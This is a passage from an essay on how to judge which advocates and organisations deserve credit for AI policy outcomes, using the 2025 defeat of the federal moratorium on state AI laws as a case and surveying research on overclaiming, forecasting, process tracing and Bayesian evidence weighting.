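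Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most outspoken Republican critic in the Senate. On Thursday 26 June, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that she had privately offered Ted Cruz, its main champion there, a shorter pause with exemptions. On Sunday they agreed to a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and appeared to exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. Transformer reports that Blackburn also hoped the deal would help her own bill on children's safety.

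At 9:55 that night, Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, published a reading of the new text titled *The AI Moratorium*. They pointed out that the text protected the listed laws only if those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, affects almost nobody except AI companies, so it would probably fail that test. Their argument relied partly on a comma, which suggested that the condition applied to the whole list, not just its last item. They concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to save would most likely lose their protection. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the text, arguing that it simply named more kinds of exempt law.

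On Monday, advocacy groups passed the analysis to Senate leaders, and the Senate Commerce Committee quoted it at length on its website. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, warned of the same loophole.

Meanwhile, two conservatives close to Trump, the lawyer Mike Davis and Steve Bannon, were running their own campaign. According to Nguyen, Davis phoned Bannon at eight that morning and asked for the first hour of Bannon's show, *War Room*. They spent the day urging the audience to contact senators, and Davis later said that 3,000 people had done so a total of 9,000 times. Bannon says he told Blackburn by phone that she did not have to compromise. Davis also texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), and Trump made no statement that night.

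At about six in the evening, Bannon announced that Blackburn had withdrawn from the deal. She confirmed it at eight, and at nine she and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, filed an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment at around four on Tuesday morning, 1 July, by 99 votes to 1.

Her office later disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. She blamed "problems with the language", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Her explanation is consistent with LawAI's analysis, but also with what Davis had told Bannon, that the compromise was worse than the original.

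### How a 99–1 vote can turn on one senator

The amendment needed 51 votes, so 48 of the 99 senators who supported it could have switched sides without changing the result. Judged by the final tally, no single senator had any counterfactual impact.

But most Republicans already knew the moratorium had lost when they voted. Neil Chilson, quoted by Mowshowitz (2025) in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, said the party's leaders were trying to reunite Republicans before the final vote on the whole bill. He called the real contest "a really close win" for the moratorium's opponents. Even Cruz voted to strike it. The only vote to keep it came from Thom Tillis, who by Chilson's account had hardly been involved.

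The count on Monday night is more informative. The 47 Democrats and their allies needed four Republicans. Nguyen reports that Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Blackburn brought the opposition to 50, and that Susan Collins then joined them. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, also names Ron Johnson as a rebel. The table shows what Blackburn's vote was worth with each possible group of rebels, assuming each decided independently. The last column takes the Democratic votes as given.

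| Republicans ready to strike the moratorium | Votes | Result | Blackburn's counterfactual impact | Her Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley, Paul, Blackburn | 50 | The moratorium stays, unless the vice-president breaks the tie against it | 0 | 0 |
| The same three and Collins | 51 | The moratorium goes | 1 | 1/4 |
| The same three, Collins and Johnson | 52 | The moratorium goes | 0 | 1/5 |

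If all four rebels' votes are needed, each rebel can claim the whole result, and their credits sum to 400%. Adding a fifth rebel reduces everyone's counterfactual impact to zero, because no single vote is then needed. With the fifth rebel, each one's Shapley value falls only from a quarter to a fifth, but that value depends on who counts as an actor. If the Democrats count too, Blackburn's share with 51 votes falls to 1/51, or about 2%.

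The senators probably did not decide independently. Blackburn had helped write the compromise, so her rejection of it made it easier for other Republicans to reject it too. Collins signed on after Blackburn filed her amendment. If Collins would not have done so otherwise, the opposition would have lost two votes without Blackburn. Even with Johnson it would have had only 50, so Blackburn was decisive after all. In this way, one person's change of mind can turn a narrow defeat into a vote of 99 to 1. We cannot tell from the tally alone whether this happened, because an amendment that was always going to pass could have ended with the same count.

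The House, where Republicans had a very small majority, may also have been a backup. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who admitted she hadn't known about the moratorium when she first voted for the bill, had threatened to vote no if the bill came back with the moratorium still in it. If she had done so and a few colleagues had joined her, the moratorium might have failed there, and Blackburn's counterfactual impact would have been to end it a few days sooner.

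### One campaign with several leaders

Several organisations claimed to have led the opposition. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, said it led a coalition of more than 140 groups. Encode AI (2025), a youth-led advocacy group, announced three days before the vote that it and three partners led a coalition of more than 140. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Success Stories* states that ARI "led the campaign to stop it". Some of these groups may have been describing the same coalition. But an officer of the Future of Life Institute told The Verge that events had gone much as Bannon and Davis described them.

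A donor who took every claim at face value would count the moratorium's defeat at least three times, which was Savoie's worry. Open Philanthropy was among ARI's funders, so a report on its grants could count the defeat again. ARI avoids this problem in its most careful sentence, which says the moratorium would probably have passed without ARI "and other advocacy organizations". That could be true even if the campaign would have succeeded with any one of them missing.

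LawAI's share of the credit depends on how its analysis combined with the phone calls. Suppose Blackburn was decisive, and either the analysis or pressure from Bannon and Davis would have moved her alone. This case has the same structure as the example of the official and the two groups, so LawAI gets 1/6 of the credit and has no counterfactual impact. If she instead needed both a reason to object and the assurance that Trump's supporters would back her, LawAI gets 1/3 of the credit and has a counterfactual impact of 1.

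LawAI's analysis may also have influenced Blackburn through Davis's calls. Davis phoned Bannon about ten hours after LawAI published it. If he took his objection from the analysis, he would not have made those calls without it, so LawAI was necessary even if the calls alone changed Blackburn's mind. Finding out where Davis got his objection would therefore reveal much more about LawAI's impact than refining the formula would.

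### Whose victory it was

*Transformer*'s editor gave Encode, ARI and LawAI much of the credit for defeating the moratorium on state AI laws, but still thought the defeat was a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety. Senator Blackburn had accepted the moratorium while she believed it spared laws on child safety and creators' rights, and she rejected it when that turned out to be wrong. The editor was willing to bet that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks, such as California's SB 1047, would have passed.

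Other observers support this reading. Mowshowitz, who worries about extreme risks, noticed that hardly anyone had mentioned them during the fight, though he presumed they had influenced people in the background. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, told AP that Republican hostility to Big Tech was "the differentiating factor".

If this is right, AI safety groups were valuable in July because they worked alongside stronger allies who wanted the same thing. A funder cannot assume that these groups would achieve as much in a fight over extreme risks alone, whatever share of the credit they deserve for this one. The alliance did hold again later in 2025, when much the same mix of child-safety groups, Trump supporters, AI safety advocates and left-wing politicians defeated another attempt by Cruz and Representative Steve Scalise, according to Transformer's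 *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

But attempts to override state laws continued. In June 2026 the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a three-year override as part of a federal framework for AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The dispute was still going on in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described a privacy group's opposition to every federal attempt since the previous December. The credit to be divided for July 2025 is therefore credit for a delay, and perhaps for better terms in whatever Congress eventually passes.

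## How far accounts by participants and opponents can be trusted

Dividing credit requires facts about who did what, and in AI policy most of those facts come from people who did the work or opposed it. Three organisations each described themselves as leading the opposition to the 2025 moratorium. All three may have been honest, because psychologists have found that honest people also overstate their share of joint work.

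### Sincere overclaiming

In 1979 the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked married couples how much responsibility each partner had for activities such as preparing breakfast, shopping and making important decisions. If both partners judged accurately, their shares would add up to 100%. *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017) gives the average total as 103%. The partners also claimed too much responsibility for starting arguments and messing up the house, so they cannot simply have been trying to look good. A likelier cause is that people remember what they did themselves, such as cooking a meal, more easily than what their partner did while they were out of the room.

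An excess of 3 points is small, but each spouse has only one other person to overlook. Schroeder, Caruso and Epley predicted in *Many hands make overlooked work* (2016) that the excess would grow with group size. They ran their cleanest test at Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry, where they randomly assigned 339 visitors to teams of three or six. Each visitor squeezed a handgrip with a built-in counter as many times as possible in one minute, then estimated their percentage of the team's total. The estimates added up to 104% on average in teams of three and nearly 114% in teams of six.

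Half of the teams had to estimate everybody else's share first. In the six-person teams that estimated only their own shares, the estimates added up to 122.8%, or about 20.5% per person, when the true average was 16.7%. The error is modest, but the visitors had just watched their teammates do the same task, and squeezing a handgrip is simple and unlikely to be a source of much pride.

Members' claimed shares added up to more when the work was less measurable. In MBA study groups with eight or more members, the claims totaled over 140% on average. Another 1,962 people recalled groups they had once belonged to, and their claims implied totals of 141% for small groups and 171% for large ones. The figures from recalled groups are less reliable because nobody asked the other members, and people may remember best the groups in which they did the most. A reanalysis of claims by academic authors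 has a similar weakness. The researchers used first authors' claims to project totals of 205% for articles with three authors and 261% for articles with six. First authors usually do more than an equal share, so even honest answers could have produced totals above 100%.

Schroeder told PsyPost that people who overclaim in this way "think their reporting is accurate". Some of the error goes away when they think about others first. MBA students who listed the names of their group's members before rating themselves claimed less credit. They gave no percentages for anyone else, so the need to keep a total below 100 can't explain the difference. Chicago Booth's *Why teams overinflate their contributions* recommends the same exercise to teams in general. The exercise is harder in AI policy, because an adviser who sends a minister a private memo seldom knows who else sent one. Overclaiming is probably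 worse there than in a museum where everyone can see everyone else.

Funders may add to this overclaiming of credit. In one experiment with groups of three, the shares of credit that members claimed added up to about 110% when all three did the work directly, and about 120% when one of them was a manager. A foundation that pays for a campaign contributes indirectly, much as a manager does.

All these experiments asked for shares of the work, not for counterfactual impact, which can properly add up to more than 100%.

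### Reasons to claim credit and reasons to deny it

Groups also choose what to report. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, CeSIA's co-founder Charbel-Raphael Segerie describes the group's website as a "showcase of impact and projects to maximize credentials" that does not necessarily reflect its daily work. One of his main measures of success is how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. He also warns funders that they may neglect work they cannot see. A group that depends on grants therefore has a reason to present the work it can document, even if other work mattered more.

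Colleagues can restrain deliberate exaggeration. Schroeder reports that collaborators tend not to believe people who claim extra credit, even when those people may have done extra work, and that other research finds such people less well liked. But collaborators can react only to claims they hear, and a grant report usually goes to the funder, who did not see the work being done.

Officials, by contrast, have an incentive to play down outside influence. A minister who says that an advocacy group changed her mind may raise doubts about who runs her department. Senator Blackburn's office, for example, blamed the moratorium's wording and disputed that Steve Bannon had persuaded her. Former White House adviser Ben Buchanan's account of the chip export controls should be read with the same caution, although an insider can describe discussions that nobody else could.

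People who advise in private often cannot claim credit, because they would then lose the trust that gave them access. The people willing to talk are therefore an unrepresentative sample of participants, and a group's silence is poor evidence that it had no influence.

### A list of fourteen outcomes

Segerie's post, published in the summer of 2026, is an example of a participant speaking publicly. It opened with fourteen questions about who had brought about particular outcomes, including the agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute and the membership of the UN's scientific panel on AI. He presented the outcomes as the work of insiders and wrote that CeSIA had participated in some of them. Three of the questions concerned the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, on which he collaborates, according to his OECD profile (*Charbel-Raphael Segerie*).

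A commenter who works closely with the French AI safety field wrote that attribution was very hard to measure and that the wins the post partly credited to CeSIA seemed unlikely to have come from its actions. Segerie answered that he had phrased the list as open questions, but he agreed that listing many major outcomes and then saying CeSIA had been in some of the rooms exaggerated CeSIA's share. He added the note that it had been absent from most of those rooms for that reason.

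In the same answer he named the only four outcomes that he attributed concretely to CeSIA, and said the public could already check them or soon would be able to. The first two were the questions added to the G7's reporting framework and the section on AI behaviour in UNESCO's draft report. The third was a video interview with Yoshua Bengio by Hugo Travers, France's most-followed news YouTuber, which has had more than 600,000 views. CeSIA spent less than a day introducing the two men and preparing the conversation. The fourth was an opinion poll in which the French public favoured red lines for AI by nine to one. CeSIA uses the poll to assure political advisers that supporting such limits is safe.

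Anyone can confirm that the video and the poll exist, but only Travers or Bengio could say whether the interview would have happened without CeSIA, and only an adviser could say whether the poll changed a decision. Outsiders can therefore check mainly CeSIA's output, an early step in its theory of impact. The two drafting claims concern a step closer to a decision, since the wording went into official documents.

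The commenter replied that the edit settled most of the worry about attribution, but also objected that invisible work has no process to correct it. By Segerie's own account, perhaps three or four people matter in a country's executive, and they all know each other. If one group gave bad advice, every other group could lose its access without learning why. The commenter also thought that a trusted adviser is under pressure not to raise unwelcome subjects, and so may end up slowing progress. Segerie had acknowledged part of this danger, writing that an adviser who never states his real beliefs risks becoming a sycophant.

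The commenter wanted advisers to set out openly what they believe and why, not to do less insider work. The exchange supports that request. Because Segerie had published his list, someone with local knowledge could correct it, which outsiders can't do with a private memo.

### Sacks's comparison with China

Opponents of the AI safety community make inferences that are at least as weak. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued on X that philanthropists had manufactured public distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes Sacks's evidence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture, had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with extreme risks from AI and traced much of their money to a few donors. Those donors had spent more than $1 billion between them, and Open Philanthropy was by far the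 largest. Sacks also cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and he attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

The funding is real, and Open Philanthropy publishes its grants. But the $1 billion covers technical research and other efforts to study or reduce the risk, so it is not the budget of a publicity campaign.

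We cannot tell from the polling figures what effect the money had. Chinese and American respondents also differ in the news they can read, what their governments tell them about AI, how much new technology has recently improved their lives, and perhaps how freely they answer pollsters. Any of these could explain some or all of the 44-point gap. A commenter made an equally poor comparison with China for nearly the opposite purpose, to argue that AI policy does not depend on people who worry about extinction.

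Sacks also had only two percentages, both from the same date. If the donors caused the distrust, Americans should have become warier as the spending grew, and faster than people in similar countries where the donors spent little. Testing either prediction requires figures from more than one date.

What people fear is a further test. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, not the extinction risk that the billionaires discuss. Adelstein sympathises with the movement, but the 2026 midterms fit his description, since candidates talked about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Sacks could reply that alarm about one danger makes people readier to believe in others. That is possible, but he would need evidence that people who heard the extinction warnings became more worried about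 their jobs.

### How experts explain failed forecasts

Participants and opponents also make predictions, and later have to explain the ones that failed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from experts and returned to the experts once the results were known. In 1988 he asked specialists whether the Soviet Union would still exist in 1993. It broke up in 1991. Overall, experts who had been at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time, according to Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*. Experts with more reason to be surprised by the results stayed nearly as confident in their theories as those with less.

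Some experts defended their forecasts by saying that they had been almost right, because the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev could have saved communism. Others said that politics is close to unpredictable, which was hard to reconcile with the high probabilities they had given. Experts can also say that they were wrong only on timing and that what they predicted will still happen. Tetlock later heard similar excuses about the Iraq War, including that a failed judgement had been "the right mistake to make under the circumstances", according to the Long Now Foundation's *Ignore confident forecasters* (2007). He called the pattern an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", meaning that these experts could not learn from any result.

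People in AI governance can use all of these defences. Supporters of California's SB 1047 can point out that the bill was one signature short of becoming law. Those who think that regulation was always coming, or that safety advocates sped up a catastrophe, can say that it hasn't happened yet.

Such defences are sometimes true, and a narrow defeat is weak evidence of a bad strategy. But in Tetlock's results, experts who turned out to be right very rarely conceded that they had almost been wrong, which suggests bias in how people use these defences. An advocate who calls the veto of SB 1047 a near miss should therefore also call the defeat of the moratorium a narrow escape. Transformer's editor came close to doing so, arguing that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks would have passed.

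Tetlock also measured how far experts changed their minds after a surprise. He distinguished hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big idea, from foxes, who draw on many. According to Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes moved about 59% as far as Bayes' rule required and hedgehogs 19%, and in some exercises hedgehogs moved the wrong way. In the earlier example, a funder is 50% confident that a campaign is a good bet and should drop to 34% when it fails. At those rates, a fox would drop only to about 41% and a hedgehog to about 47%.

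Many of the experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had, much like the people Fischhoff questioned about Nixon's trips.

### Weighing what people say

How much a statement should change a listener's mind depends on how often the speaker would make it if it were false. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a group influenced a clause in a law. Suppose also that such groups claim credit for 90% of the clauses they influenced and 60% of those they did not. Finally, assume that officials credit an outside group 20% of the time when it influenced a clause and 2% of the time when it did not.

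| Statement | Chance of hearing it if the group had influence | Chance of hearing it if it had none | Outsider's belief in the influence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group claims credit | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| The group does not claim credit | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| The official credits the group | 20% | 2% | 91% |
| The official does not credit the group | 80% | 98% | 45% |

The percentages are invented, but they show why statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. The group's claim and the official's silence are likely in either case, so neither is strong evidence. By the same reasoning, Sacks's admission that Americans distrust AI is more credible than his claim that donors are to blame, because an ally of the AI industry gains little by admitting the distrust and a good deal by blaming donors for it.

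A speaker's incentives depend on the audience. When the Trump administration attacked effective altruists in 2026, groups linked to the movement had a reason to play down their influence in public, even if they still described it proudly to donors. Readers with access to both accounts should compare them. Segerie's admission that CeSIA was absent from most of the meetings is believable because it could have hurt his standing with funders. But he made it after a challenge, when refusing would also have hurt him, so it deserves a little less weight than an unprompted admission.

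It also helps to separate what a witness saw from what they inferred. Segerie knows whether CeSIA wrote a section for UNESCO, but he does not claim to know who convinced Rishi Sunak. An interviewer can make witnesses less likely to unintentionally overstate their role by asking who else worked on a policy before asking what they did themselves. The interviewer should then ask for a memo, draft or forecast that the witness wrote before the decision, because a later grant application or fading memory can't have affected it.

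## Tests for whether a group influenced a policy

An old memo or draft helps an investigator only if it would probably have looked different if the group had had no influence. Evaluators, who assess programmes for funders and governments, use a method from political science called *process tracing* that is based on this idea. It tests rival explanations of a single event by looking for the traces that each should have left.

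### Four tests

Suppose a country passes an AI law with a clause requiring companies to report any model that resists being shut down. An advocacy group says the clause is there because of its work. An investigator could check this claim using the four tests that the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished in 1997, according to TASO's *Process tracing briefing*.

| Test | Example | If the investigator finds it | If a thorough search does not find it |
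|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The minister met the group twice that year | The claim is slightly more likely | The claim is slightly less likely |
| Hoop | The group proposed the clause before it appeared in any government draft | The claim survives, but so may its rivals | The claim is almost certainly false |
| Smoking gun | The first draft repeats a paragraph of the group's memo, including a wrong cross-reference | The claim is much more likely | The claim is slightly less likely, since officials often rewrite what they borrow |
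| Doubly decisive | The complete drafting file shows that officials had rejected the clause, then added it because of the group's memo | The claim is almost certainly true and its rivals false | The claim is almost certainly false |

BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, points out that evidence of the last kind is rare in evaluations. In practice, investigators mostly combine hoop, smoking-gun and straw-in-the-wind tests.

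In *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, the evaluation researcher Befani (2020) gives invented probabilities for a similar case, in which one organisation's report may have influenced another's strategy. The last two columns below assume an initial 50% probability that the report influenced the strategy.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if there was influence | Chance if there was none | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
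|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two documents broadly agree | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| They share a lot of identical text | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |
| The organisation shared confidential drafts of its report | 70% | 15% | 82% | 26% |

Broad agreement between a policy and a group's position is a hoop test. Finding agreement proves little, because many organisations may hold the same position, but a clear disagreement nearly rules out the group's influence. Identical text is a smoking-gun test, meaning that finding it strongly supports influence, while its absence does little to rule influence out. Befani classes the shared drafts as a straw-in-the-wind test, which provides only weak evidence either way.

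Befani warns that evaluators tend to look for smoking-gun evidence that would confirm a favoured explanation and to neglect hoop tests that could rule it out. Evaluators may also study one organisation's contacts with an official and ignore everyone else's. A funder who gives an evaluator only its own grantee's memos makes this mistake more likely, because a paragraph in one of those memos could also have reached the ministry in another group's paper.

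### Contribution analysis

Process tracing works back from an outcome to its causes, but a funder more often wants to know whether a particular programme helped. John Mayne, who had worked for Canada's auditor general, developed contribution analysis for programmes that are hard to test by experiment. ILAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2008) sets out his six steps. A funder could apply them to a programme that places technical fellows in a parliament, where some of them worked on the AI law.

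1. Set out the question. The funder decides what it wants to know, how sure it needs to be and what else could have produced the law. It also asks whether a programme of this size could plausibly have mattered. If the programme consists of two junior fellows, the funder may decide to stop here.
2. Write down the theory of impact, which Mayne calls a theory of change, with the assumptions and risks at each link. One assumption might be that members of parliament ask their fellows about AI. One risk is that the fellows spend their days answering constituents' letters.
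3. Collect the existing evidence on whether each step happened, whether the assumptions held and what other influences were at work.
4. Assemble the "contribution story" and look for its weak links. The files may show that fellows wrote briefings but not that any member read them.
5. Gather new evidence on the weak links, for instance by interviewing the members and their other advisers.
6. Revise the story, and return to the fourth step if it is still weak.

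Mayne would infer that the programme contributed if its theory was sound, the fellows did the planned work, the expected results followed, and the funder had either ruled out other influences or acknowledged their share.

The number of links the funder must check depends on what earlier research has established. In a vaccination programme, confirming that people were vaccinated may be enough, because previous programmes have shown that immunity follows. Nobody has comparable evidence that briefing a legislator leads to a safer AI law, so the funder must check the later steps as well as counting briefings.

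A contribution story can also be coherent but wrong. The fellows may have written good briefings for a member who already supported the clause. Every step would then have happened as planned, but the programme would have changed nothing. Contribution analysis gives little guidance on what evidence would reveal this, so *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (Befani and Mayne, 2014) added the process-tracing tests to it.

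Befani and Mayne imagine a region where girls' test scores rise after teachers are trained to support girls. A rival explanation is that a garment factory employing many girls closed, leaving them more time to study. Befani and Mayne start with hoop tests because these can eliminate an explanation quickly. If the training reached few teachers, or the girls complain widely about their teachers, the training is an unlikely cause. If no factory closed, the rival explanation is ruled out. If both explanations survive, the evaluator looks for evidence that only one of them would have produced.

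Smoking-gun evidence that the training helped would still not rule out the factory, because both could have helped. David Collier treated rival explanations as mutually exclusive in his 2011 article on the four tests, but accepted in his *2019 Addendum* that they need not be. Two advocacy groups can therefore each have good evidence that they influenced the same clause. Process tracing also does not measure how much each contributed. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* states that the method can show how a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate an intervention's net effect.

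### Judging the advocates instead

Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former foundation official, doubt that standard evaluation methods suit advocacy. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011) compares two well-funded American campaigns with similar strategies. Supporters of health care reform and supporters of a cap on carbon emissions both spent years building broad coalitions. In 2010 Congress passed the health care law, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck.

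They distrust fixed metrics partly because political progress is uneven. A cause can go nowhere for decades and then succeed within months, so a funder who checks for progress every year would stop funding it too early. Interim victories can also mislead, because a modest early law may persuade politicians that they have dealt with the problem, or alert opponents who had not noticed it. Tactics can also stop working as opponents adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls was once an effective way to show mass support, but by their account it became nearly useless once everyone did it.

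In a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. Advocates have to load the bullet or they will waste their chance, but the timing of that chance is mostly random.

Teles and Schmitt would judge a funder's grants together, over as many years as possible, and would evaluate advocates more than individual campaigns. They would ask whether an organisation notices political changes, adapts to them and attracts talented people, and whether policymakers take it seriously. Their ideal evaluator resembles an intelligence analyst who knows the local politics well and has learned how far to trust each informant.

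The objection is that this substitutes reputation for evidence. Teles and Schmitt concede that competitors may judge each other too harshly and friends too generously. They still think that people in a policy network usually know which of their peers do good work. But a group's reputation may rest on a disputed success. If people respect a group because they believe it won the reporting clause, their respect cannot confirm that it did. This risk is greater in the AI safety community, where funders, grantees and the people who assess them often know one another and hear the same stories.

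Three staff members of the Walton Family Foundation argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that funders can rely on independently verifiable data instead. Their foundation had helped pay for *The Widget Effect*, a 2009 report on how American schools evaluate teachers. Soon after it came out, the education secretary, Arne Duncan, cited it in a speech, and they took this as clear evidence of impact. For a later report, they set targets in advance for measures including press coverage and downloads.

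Anyone can check these figures, but they measure attention rather than influence. Duncan may already have agreed with the report and wanted something to cite, and a download does not change a school's rules. Using numbers does not remove judgement either. Teles and Schmitt, replying to professional evaluators on the Stanford Social Innovation Review website, described a planning guide that listed 43 possible activities, interim outcomes and impacts. An evaluator still uses judgement to pick from that list, but less openly.

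Reputation is most useful for deciding whom to fund next, because that decision depends on what a group is likely to do. In a dispute over who caused a particular clause, reputation can at most supply a starting probability, and documents should be able to change it.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Befani and a colleague, Stedman-Bryce, combined contribution analysis with process tracing and Bayes' rule, and called the result Contribution Tracing. They illustrated it with an evaluation of a campaign for universal health care in Ghana, according to BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*. The calculation is simplest in odds:

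new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

The ratio in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose the investigator starts with a 20% chance that the group was decisive, meaning that without the group the law would not contain the reporting clause. The odds are then 1 to 4, or 0.25. The group then shows the investigator a thank-you letter from the minister. She would have sent one with probability 0.6 if the group was decisive and 0.4 if it was not, because ministers thank many people.

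0.25 × (0.6 / 0.4) = 0.375, or a probability of 27%

Next the investigator finds an early internal draft that contains the group's unusual wording. The chance of finding such a draft is 0.3 if the group was decisive, since officials might have put the idea in their own words, but only 0.02 if the group was not.

0.375 × (0.3 / 0.02) = 5.625, or a probability of 85%

The letter adds 7 percentage points, and the draft adds 58. If the investigator had read the draft and not found the wording, the probability would have fallen only from 27% to 21%.

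Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the group was decisive. They may not be, because a friendly adviser in the minister's office might both arrange thank-you letters and paste friends' wording into drafts, even when the minister wanted the clause anyway. If the chance of finding a group's wording in a draft is 0.05 instead of 0.02 among groups that were not decisive but received a letter, the final probability is 69%.

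The assumption that clues are independent matters even more when there are many weak ones. Befani calculates that ten independent clues, each with a probability of 0.6 if a claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, raise a 50% belief in the claim to over 98%. But if the clues are accounts from ten people who all heard the story at the same conference, together they add little more evidence than one account would.

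In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (2017), the political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman object to comparing a claim with its bare negation. They illustrate the problem with a 2005 Chilean reform that abolished a tax break for the rich. Fairfield had argued that the right-wing opposition gave in because the president publicly challenged it to act on its own complaints about inequality. One rival explanation is that Chile's party system encourages consensus. Another is that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005, because fewer of their assets qualified for the tax break.

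Members of the governing coalition told Fairfield that they had considered abolishing the tax break several times before, but had dropped the idea each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judge this evidence 1,000 times more likely if the president's challenge explains the reform than if the party system does, since the party system had not changed. They consider it much weaker evidence against another explanation, that the rich had less to lose, because it is only about twice as likely if the president's challenge explains the reform instead.

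Applying this to the reporting clause exposes a weakness in the 85% figure. The group's wording in the draft is strong evidence that officials had help writing the clause, but much weaker evidence against the explanation that the minister had already decided on such a clause and then asked the group to word it. If that explanation was a serious possibility, 0.02 is far too low.

Fairfield and Charman would also drop the four named tests, because evidence differs only in degree. In one published example of a smoking gun, the evidence has a probability of 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. That evidence would raise belief in the claim from 20% to just 50%.

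They admit that nobody can derive exact probabilities from interviews and documents, and that using numbers may give a false impression of precision. The work is also slow, and their full analysis of the Chilean reform is longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered three other cases as well. They see more value in using the numbers to locate a disagreement. A sceptic who puts the chance of the wording at 0.10 instead of 0.02, but accepts everything else, ends at 53% instead of 85%. The sceptic and the group's supporters then know that they disagree about how easily the phrase could have reached the draft in some other way, and they can start by searching for earlier documents that used it.

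### What an experiment can show

Researchers can sometimes avoid these guesses by choosing at random which policymakers to inform. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, did this at a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected Brazilian mayors. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on studies showing that people pay more of their taxes when they receive reminder letters, which are cheap and easy to send.

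Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, and they were younger and better educated than those who stayed away, so comparing them with everybody else would have been misleading. The economists instead compared all the invited mayors with all the others, then scaled up the difference to allow for those who did not attend. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited measured the result by telephone 15 to 24 months later.

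In the group without invitations, 31.7% of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the plausible range is from about zero to 21. Tax officials gave similar answers to mayors, which makes it less likely that mayors were trying to please the researchers. The session had no detectable effect on an unrelated policy, electronic procurement.

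Hjort and colleagues point out that a costlier or more controversial policy might not spread so easily. Some mayors may also have acted because they learned that reminder letters existed, or because respected universities seemed to recommend them, rather than because of the studies' results. A politician would have to do much more to act on a briefing about extreme risks from AI than on one about tax letters, and there is no comparable set of trials to present.

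Even a perfect trial of this kind measures only an average effect and cannot identify the towns where the session mattered. If the mayors who attended would otherwise have used reminders as often as the mayors who weren't invited, about 42% of them used reminders after the session, and three-quarters of those would have done so anyway. The starting probability that the session made the difference in any one of these towns is therefore about 25%. An investigator would need the town's own records to refine that estimate.

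A randomized trial can test smaller parts of advocacy, but not a one-off summit held by one government, because there is no second group of governments to compare it with. A group that plans to brief 140 legislators could randomly choose 70 to brief first, then compare what the two halves say in public before briefing the rest. Legislators talk to each other, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. The trial would also measure changes in what legislators say, which may not lead to a change in the law.

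### The records that would settle most disputes

For a single policy, four kinds of record would answer most of the questions that participants now argue about from memory.

- Dated drafts show when a clause first appeared and whose wording it resembled at that point. They can rule out a group whose memo came later.
- Meeting logs show who had the chance to persuade an official, including people who have never claimed credit. On their own they are straws in the wind.
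- Emails and messages can show why an official changed a draft, and whether the minister had chosen the policy before asking anyone for wording. In the moratorium fight, a message from that Monday morning might show whether Mike Davis took his objection from LawAI's analysis.
- Interviews with officials who opposed the policy bring in people who followed the argument closely and have no success of their own to advertise. They may remember when they began to lose and who had changed the minister's mind. Some will prefer to blame outsiders for their defeat.

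Missing records can also be evidence, if the investigator had good reason to expect them. TASO's briefing borrows the example of feeling for change in a pocket: if you feel no coins, the pocket is almost certainly empty. If a complete set of ministry emails contained no trace of the group, that would be strong evidence against its claim. It would be very weak evidence if officials had settled the clause by telephone.

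## Who caused the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit

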